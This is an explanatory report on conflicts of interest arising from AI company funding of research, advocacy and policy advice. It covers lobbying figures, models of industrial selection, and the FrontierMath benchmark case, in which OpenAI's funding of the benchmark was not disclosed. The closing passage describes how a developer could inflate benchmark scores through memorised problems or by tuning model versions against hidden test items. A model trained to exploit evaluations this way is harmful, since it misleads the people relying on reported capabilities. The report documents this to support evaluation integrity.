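# Conflicts of interest when AI companies fund safety research, advocacy and education for policymakers

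## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how AI company money reaches policy advice

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence need advice from people who understand it, and AI companies pay for a good deal of that advice. The companies, their executives and their shareholders fund academic research on AI risk, outside testing of new models, advocacy groups, technical advisers in congressional offices and courses for legislative staff. The most important funders are the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. They stand to gain or lose a lot from lawmakers' decisions on testing, liability or copyright. So the people who advise on the rules often have a financial tie to the companies the rules would bind.

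### Conflict of interest, bias, corruption and capture

Under a widely used definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, a person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment". That interest can be money, or any loyalty, concern or emotion that makes the person's judgment less reliable than it would normally be. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) applies this definition to research on language-processing software.

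Both parts have to be present. A company's lobbyist has an obvious interest but no conflict, because officials don't rely on the lobbyist for an impartial view. A scientist on a government advisory panel who draws a salary from the same company does have a conflict, because the panel is supposed to get the scientist's honest opinion. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. The term describes a situation, which anyone can establish from contracts and payrolls without knowing the scientist's motives.

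Conflicts in this sense are common. Bosten and Kleinberg checked author affiliations on 58,687 language-processing papers and found that 27.65% had at least one company-affiliated author. The share rose to more than one in three in 2024. They count every such paper as a conflict, including 1,574 written entirely by company staff. If you think people publishing openly as company staff owe readers only ordinary honesty, those 1,574 papers aren't conflicts, and the overall figure falls to about 25%.

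An invented case shows how a conflict of interest differs from three things people often confuse with it. Dr Hale, a university computer scientist, advises a Senate committee on whether AI companies should have to let outsiders test their models before release. A company that opposes the rule pays for half her laboratory. Hale has a conflict of interest from the day she starts advising, whatever advice she gives.

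Now suppose Hale rates the testing rule as less useful than she would have without the grant. That is bias, and she may be unaware of it. If the company instead offers to renew the grant if she advises against the rule, and she agrees, that is corruption, because she has sold her advice. Regulatory capture concerns what the government does. If the committee drops the rule because of the company's influence, and the public is worse off as a result, the company has captured the policy.

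Any of these can occur without the others. Hale could take the bribe, but the committee could ignore her. The committee could also drop a useful rule after hearing only honest witnesses, because only the company's experts had time to testify. And if the rule was bad, dropping it is not capture, however much the company paid.

This use of "capture" follows *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues' definition is broader and also covers lobbying that weakens rules. They doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that serve the interests of the companies making them.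 The public interest is also hard to define. The experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

### Why governments need the companies' help

It is close to impossible for governments to avoid these conflicts by refusing advice from anyone with a stake in AI policy, because the companies hold the models, the training data and much of the expertise. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since it gives regulators insight into the technology. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulator, all present in AI, make capture more likely. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, points out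 that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where the witnesses came from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The witnesses offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The committee probably couldn't easily tell the two apart, because it relied on the witnesses for expertise it lacked.

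Universities are often no more independent, because research on large models takes computing power that few of them own. Governments are also short of money for expertise. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no budget or need an outside party to pay for them.

### The channels

Company money reaches policy advice by at least six routes. In the table, "in-kind support" means help other than money, such as free model use, computing time or early access to a model. A "third-party evaluator" is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI models or reviews the developer's safety claims.

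| Channel | Who pays | Who receives | Which policymakers listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and contracts | AI companies | University laboratories, think tanks, makers of AI tests, third-party evaluators | Agencies and legislators who rely on published findings |
| In-kind support and access | AI companies | Researchers and third-party evaluators | Regulators and government testing bodies |
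| Salaries of fellows in government | Companies or foundations, often through a nonprofit | Technical advisers on temporary posts | The legislator or official whose office hosts the fellow |
| Travel and courses | Companies, or nonprofits with industry donors | Congressional staff | The staff themselves and the members they brief |
| Coalitions and political committees | Companies, executives and investors | Advocacy groups and election campaigns | Legislators and candidates |
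| Gifts from shareholders | Founders, staff and investors who own company shares | Safety nonprofits and think tanks, sometimes through a foundation | Anyone those groups advise |

The routes differ in how close the payer is to the decision. A fellow works in the office that drafts the bill. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that extra technical expertise made congressional offices at least somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Depending on the bill, that could make the policy better or just softer. Shareholders' gifts are the furthest removed. The company pays nothing and may dislike what the recipient says, but the donor's wealth still rises and falls with the company's value.

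Money can also shift a debate without changing anyone's mind. The same staffer pointed out that companies can find people who already agree with them and support those people with positions such as advisory posts or endowed chairs. These people may all be sincere, but there are more of them, with more time to write and testify, than there would be without the money.

US law sorts the organisations and activities involved into a few forms, which differ in how much politics they allow and in whether the public can see the donors:

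- A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity that may lobby only to a limited extent and may not campaign for candidates.
- A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, generally without naming its donors in public.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it names its donors and does not coordinate with candidates.
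- Registered lobbying is paid work to influence federal officials, which organisations report in quarterly filings together with what they spent.

Election spending through groups that need not name their donors goes by the name of dark money.

### How much the companies spend

Those filings make registered lobbying the easiest part to measure. The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are from Fortune (2026), and those for the second quarter are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*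 (2026).

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Meta and Alphabet spend far more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two younger companies' spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta's spending has held roughly steady, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts it at $5.9 million for the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in the same quarter, up 22% from the quarter before.

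POGO and Issue One evidently count lobbying spending differently. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. Axios reports only $3.57 million for Google that quarter, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, as Fortune notes, and Google is one of them. More importantly, the totals cover everything a company lobbies on. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI.

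Even estimates meant to cover only AI lobbying are large. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, though it included anyone with even a single mention of AI in a filing.

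*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, finds that AI companies and wealthy individuals in the industry put more than $180 million into allied super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 million on lobbying from January 2025 to June 2026, though the comparison is loose because the $180 million includes gifts from executives and investors. Not all of this money supports the same policies. POGO notes that the companies differ on regulation and that some favour more oversight.

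### How influence works, according to two studies

Spending totals reveal little about what the money does. To study that question, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a serving congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank staff in the US, the UK and the EU. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Interviewees reviewed a table of possible mechanisms, added any that were missing and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

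Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company might tell officials that regulation would make the US lose an arms race with China, or publish a safety policy that lawmakers then treat as the template. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which industry funding and computing power shape what universities study, came up in 10. Information management, in which a company withholds awkward facts or releases flattering ones, came up in nine; one interviewee cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. The prestige of technology executives and the capture of news media each came up in seven.

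Only four experts called donations and gifts an important mechanism. That finding is probably out of date, since the interviews took place more than two years before the midterms that drew the $180 million. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture that dominates public argument. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

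Seventeen interviews with a non-random sample can show what informed people believed, but not how often a dinner or a grant changed a decision. Interviewees who have just read a list of mechanisms may well report more of them. The study comes from a centre at the research organisation RAND, and its acknowledgments credit "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them, which raises a mild question about its own funding.

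The second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of influence in 100 news stories from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and 249 cases that fitted them, according to *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary by the University of Edinburgh, which was involved in the study. "Narrative capture", above all the claim that regulation stifles innovation, was among the most frequent patterns. This is consistent with the interviews, where agenda-setting came first. Another frequent pattern was "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

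The count of 249 cases is limited evidence of capture because it comes from news stories, which record what journalists found worth reporting, and reporters look harder at large companies during a summit. An executive who tells a newspaper that a law is red tape is making an argument, which is sometimes correct. Under the test that Wei and colleagues use, this would be capture only if the argument changed the policy and the public was worse off as a result. A tally of press reports cannot establish either. The researchers who counted the cases say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though they think the first "certainly seems to hint at" the second.

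## How funding shapes research findings

An official who discounts a lobbyist's memo may still take a published study at face value, so it matters whether funding can change what studies find. In medicine, studies tend to favour the interests of whoever paid for them, a pattern called the funding effect. It doesn't seem to come from sloppy or fraudulent work. The reviews that document it also rate the methods of company-sponsored trials as at least as good as those of independent trials, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (2023). This raises the question of how funding can skew a body of evidence when the researchers are honest.

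### How honest work adds up to a lopsided record

Funding can start to bias research when the question is chosen. Most harms have more than one cause, and a company can pay for research on causes other than its own products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give the example of Coca-Cola, which funds extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Such research can be excellent and still serve the funder's interests. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who established that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner explain in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that his work was valuable to the industry because it identified a cause of lung cancer other than cigarettes.

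The company also chooses whom to fund. It can pay scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that favor it, without interfering in their work, just as it can support advisers who already agree with it.

A company can also influence research by controlling the data. In 2020 Meta worked with academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". While the study ran, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which left less of that content to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that reviewers and editors couldn't allow for these measures because nobody had disclosed them when the papers came out. In an earlier Meta programme, academics waited almost two years for data. After several papers had used the data, they learned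 that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta left these users out on purpose.

Small statistical decisions can also affect findings. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's own research on how Facebook benefits well-being used a looser limit of 10%. The election project was stricter and corrected for the number of outcomes it tested, which is good practice when a study tests many. One of its experiments found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of chance producing an effect at least that large was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. If researchers test for benefits loosely and for harms strictly, the literature as a whole will make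 the product look better than it is, even though each choice is defensible.

Once a study is done, company scientists generally need permission to publish it. Suppose a platform tests 20 measures against hate speech, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that result, readers see a properly conducted study of a measure that appears to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, though outsiders can't tell how many measures the company has tried.

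Researchers may also censor themselves, though this is the hardest step to document because nobody can count the papers they decide not to write. Social media companies can withdraw access to data, and X told some academics to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Fear of losing access may make researchers less willing to publish work based on data they gathered without the company's help.

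### Industrial selection

The choice of whom to fund is the step with the best-developed theory. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a company can bias a whole field without changing any researcher's mind.

In a hypothetical field, 100 research groups each complete one study a year on whether a product is harmful. Fifty groups use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and the other fifty use a method that finds it in 20%. Together they publish 100 studies a year, of which 40 (30 + 10) find harm.

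The product's maker now pays the second fifty groups enough to triple their output. They publish 150 studies a year, of which 30 find harm. The first fifty groups still publish 50, of which 30 find harm. In total, 60 of 200 studies find harm, so the share has fallen from 40% to 30%. Nobody cheated or changed a method, and the number of studies that find harm rose from 40 to 60.

The effect can continue after the funding ends. Suppose new scientists learn their methods from existing groups in proportion to how much those groups publish. The second method now accounts for three-quarters of all studies, so in the next generation 75 groups use it and 25 use the first.

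| Situation | Studies a year | Studies that find harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company pays | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Company triples the second method's output | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Next generation, company has stopped paying | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Next generation, company still pays | 250 | 60 | 24% |

Either method in the example could be the more accurate one. If the second is more accurate, the company has improved the research record. Selection does harm when the sponsor prefers a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

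Holman and Bruner's real case comes from heart medicine. Arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) come before most heart attacks, and in 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing them might save lives. He warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse. The Harvard group judged drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to measure. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the arrhythmias went away, which takes days or weeks.

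Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. They paid Morganroth, who had held the same views before receiving their money, and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the default measure, even among scientists without company money. Then in 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly raised the odds of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

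To answer the possible objection that the money must have influenced these scientists unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists whose beliefs funding cannot affect. Each scientist compares leaving patients untreated, which succeeds 50% of the time, with giving them the company's drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In every round, the scientists run trials of whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own and their contacts' results, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

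The scientists' methods differ. Scientist *i* records success with the drug at a rate *p*ᵢ, which the simulation draws at random from a bell curve centred on the true 45%. The wider the curve, the more the methods in the community differ. A high *p*ᵢ means that the scientist measures success in a way that flatters the drug, as counting arrhythmias did. The company funds scientist *i* if

*p*ᵢ > 0.45 + *T*

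With *T* set at 0.03, it funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money pays for trials beyond the 50 to 100 that each scientist already runs per round. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one who remains. The chance of copying any given scientist equals that scientist's share of all the trials, so those who run the most trials are the most likely to be copied.

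Even without company funding, the community settled on the better option less often as its methods became more varied. Company funding reduced that rate further, and larger amounts reduced it more. When all the scientists used the same method, the company could not select among them by method, so its money had no effect. The bias therefore requires scientists who use different methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a sponsor free to choose which scientists to fund.

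Holman and Bruner also added a public funder to their model, one that supports the most productive scientists. This made the problem worse, because company money had helped those scientists become productive. In the heart-drug case, many company-funded researchers also won public grants. In the model, the public funder improved matters when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a public agency could follow this rule, because it would need to know which scientists had company money, and scientists' disclosures are unreliable. They also object that the simulated company knows every scientist's bias in advance, which no real funder does. So they built a version of the simulation with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error from the studies it pays for. They expected this to weaken the bias, but the company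 still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. Adding a second funder that gave grants at random counteracted much of the effect. They suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check.

These simulations show that selection alone can bias a field. They can't show how large the effect is in any real field, and they assume that the company prefers the wrong answer.

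### How true results can mislead officials

A company can influence policymakers without funding any research. Weatherall and colleagues modelled two tactics from the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. In one, which they call selective sharing, a propagandist passes on real studies by independent scientists, but only those that happen to favour the industry.

Their simulated scientists compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new option, hear from some of the scientists and also hear from the propagandist. On average, a policymaker's belief *B* that the new option is better changes from one round to the next as follows:

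*B*ₜ₊₁ = *Y*ₛ × *Y*ₚ × *B*ₜ

The scientists' factor *Y*ₛ is greater than 1 and moves the policymaker's belief towards the truth, while the propagandist's factor *Y*ₚ is less than 1 and moves it away. If their product is below 1, each round of genuine evidence leaves the policymaker further from the truth. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

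Small studies are much more likely than large ones to mislead by chance. If the new option works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show fewer than five successes and so point the wrong way. Twenty scientists would give the propagandist about five such studies every round. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one in a thousand would mislead. Policymakers also did better when they listened to more scientists and when the difference between the options was large.

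In the second tactic, biased production, the industry runs its own honest studies and publishes only those whose results suit it. Its best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With a budget of 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the roughly 450 that would be failures. This costs more than selective sharing and often works less well. Even a well-meaning intermediary can do some harm. When a simulated journalist reported one result from each side, policymakers never learned faster than they did from a random pair of results, and they often learned much more slowly.

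Weatherall and colleagues concede that a model can't establish what happened with tobacco, so they rely on historians' work with industry documents. The policymakers in their model are also rather gullible. They never ask why one source brings only one kind of result, though an experienced congressional aide probably would. Even a suspicious aide would still have to find the missing studies, and tracking who funded what wouldn't help, because every study the propagandist passes on comes from independent researchers.

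### What the research on drugs, tobacco and sugar found

Medicine has the best data on the funding effect because most reports of drug trials name their sponsor, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest synthesis, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews.

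The 2012 edition, which drew on 48 studies, found that company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies came out positive, about 66 of every 100 company-funded ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that company-funded studies were also less likely to find harms.

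The amount of company involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since trials of successful treatments attract more citations.

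Research on food and tobacco also links industry funding to findings that favour the funder. Bosten and Kleinberg cite Lesser and colleagues' 2007 analysis of nutrition research, in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. In the literature that Bak-Coleman and colleagues survey, reviewers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

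None of these comparisons assigned sponsors to studies at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Companies have good reason to save their most expensive trials for drugs they expect to work, while public funders may test drugs that are less likely to work. That would give companies more positive results even without bias. Company trials also tend to be larger, which makes them more likely to detect a real benefit.

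A company can also tilt the results in its favor by testing its drug against a poorly chosen rival or at an unsuitable dose, measuring a convenient stand-in for health, or leaving its failures unpublished. Standard quality checks can miss all of this, which may be why sponsored trials score so well on them. The 2012 review also found that some company-funded studies drew conclusions their own data did not support.

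*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews economic studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including rival statins. This pattern is hard to explain by companies choosing to fund studies of drugs likely to do well, because two makers can't both be right that their own drug is the better buy unless they looked at different patients or prices.

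The effect doesn't appear everywhere, though. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found that sponsored trials reported more positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, and both were among the six. The surgical studies may have been too small to detect an effect of the usual size, but they are a reason not to assume that funding affects every field as it does drug research.

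### What researchers have measured in AI

No comparable body of evidence exists for AI. Most of the available studies count industry ties, research topics or citations, and none of those below tests whether company money distorts a paper's conclusions. This is harder to test than in medicine, where hundreds of trials measure whether a drug works and a positive result clearly benefits the sponsor. Many AI papers introduce a new method or dataset, so it isn't obvious what a biased conclusion would look like.

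Bosten and Kleinberg found company-affiliated authors on more than a quarter of language-processing papers. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, but only 18% at workshops. They counted affiliations, not grants, so their figures would not include a professor whose laboratory companies fund. Most readers of that professor's papers would not learn about the funding either, because the association behind these conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

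In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who had funded them. They report that between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of papers with no funding.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers |
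|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The comparison of 12% with 4% exaggerates the gap. The percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each. So a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Comparing medians is fairer, and the median company-funded paper still has roughly twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

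However, funding explains very little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and read it as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%. Some of the citation advantage also comes from useful tools. Researchers across the field cite PyTorch, a software library that Meta created, because they use it.

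The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers tend to cite one another. The tendency is small, about 2% above the average for other papers, and papers in the other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite their own group.

Companies' choice of research topics bears more directly on policy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people use the systems, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright.

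Strauss and colleagues attribute this largely to commercial incentives, and companies do have reasons not to publicise problems that could lead to lawsuits. But universities had no products to protect, and if commercial interest were the main cause, the gap between their 6% and the companies' 4% should be wider. Lack of data probably explains more of the neglect at universities, since companies hold nearly all the records of how people use deployed AI. The percentages also depend on keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which can miss relevant papers. The paper's first page discloses that Tim O'Reilly, one of its four authors, is affiliated with his own publishing company, which gives him an interest in seeing more research on copyright.

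The most thorough study of undisclosed ties covers research on social media, whose companies include the major AI developers Meta and Google. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their staff within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the authors could have disclosed.

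Many of these ties are mild. The most common kind was having worked with a company's staff, and a tie to Microsoft counted even if the paper was about Facebook. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The four researchers also declare that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and that Microsoft has supported a research centre to which the same two belong.

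Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This estimate is less certain, because the part about reviewers extrapolates from 82 people who agreed to be named.

The pattern of company ties across research topics fits the theory of industrial selection fairly well. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. The data can't show whether the companies changed what these authors studied or chose people who already studied those topics. In Holman and Bruner's model, choosing such people is enough to skew a field's findings.

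### The dispute over undisclosed affiliations

"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy", published by 17 researchers in 2024, argues that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that too high a standard delays rules that would produce the evidence, such as transparency requirements. It adds that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to put off regulation.

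They also allege that the article did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its 17 authors: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Their roles included vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founder of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. New AI rules might affect any of these companies.

The article originally did not disclose that affiliations had been omitted. In October 2024, a note was added stating that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the piece reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note inadequate because it does not identify which authors have unlisted affiliations or with which companies.

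The criticism of the article's disclosure is strong. The article listed only university affiliations, which gave readers reason to treat its authors as disinterested academics. That kind of reliance turns an interest into a conflict of interest. A legislator could reasonably have read the article differently after learning that a Meta executive had signed it. Readers of the later note learn that there is something to look up but have to find it themselves.

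Casper and colleagues go further when they call the industry ties "conveniently hidden". That suggests a motive, but they offer no evidence of one, and senior posts at well-known companies are not much of a secret. They also don't show that the ties affected the article's argument. Twelve other people signed the same text without being accused of anything, and it called for a registry, incident reporting and research into transparency requirements, which companies don't always welcome. Casper and colleagues are also on the other side of the policy debate. The omission is still not excusable, but it doesn't make the article's argument about evidence wrong.

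### The case for company money

The best argument for company funding is that much of the work would not happen without it, since most universities lack the companies' data and computing power. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared for predicting the structure of proteins. DeepMind conceived, carried out and paid for that research.

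Access may matter even more than money. Even with a large public grant, an outside scientist can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. Companies also pay for specialised work with few other obvious funders, such as some AI safety research and the FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI funded. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want industry and universities to separate completely. They value the data companies can provide and the chance to turn academic findings into better products.

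The argument is weaker for ordinary academic research. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, companies funded about 10% of papers at the leading AI conferences, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%, so other funders were evidently willing to pay for most of it. The argument is strongest for research on the largest models, where companies also have the most control over who gets access and on what terms.

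Company money doesn't prevent scientists from finding harm. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that many company-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs' dangers. That trial could settle the question because it counted deaths, which the favoured method had left out. An AI equivalent would need records of what happens when people use deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to such records, probably with some legal protection in return, since the records could expose the companies to lawsuits.

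## The FrontierMath benchmark and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI, created it with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and owned the problems, but the paper introducing the benchmark didn't mention the company. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath.

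### From launch to apology

Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret because a model trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without doing any mathematics. Scores on a leaked benchmark therefore partly measure memorization. At launch, the best models solved under 2% of the problems.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers couldn't tell from the acknowledgement that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

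The access became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, as Meyer reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

### What the contract said

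Later that month, Epoch described the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. This requirement let the company with the most to gain from a good score decide when the public learned of its role.

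OpenAI's promise not to train models on the problems was only verbal. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders would still have struggled to check it without seeing the training data. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered only training, but a developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its problems, by running each experimental version of the model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score.

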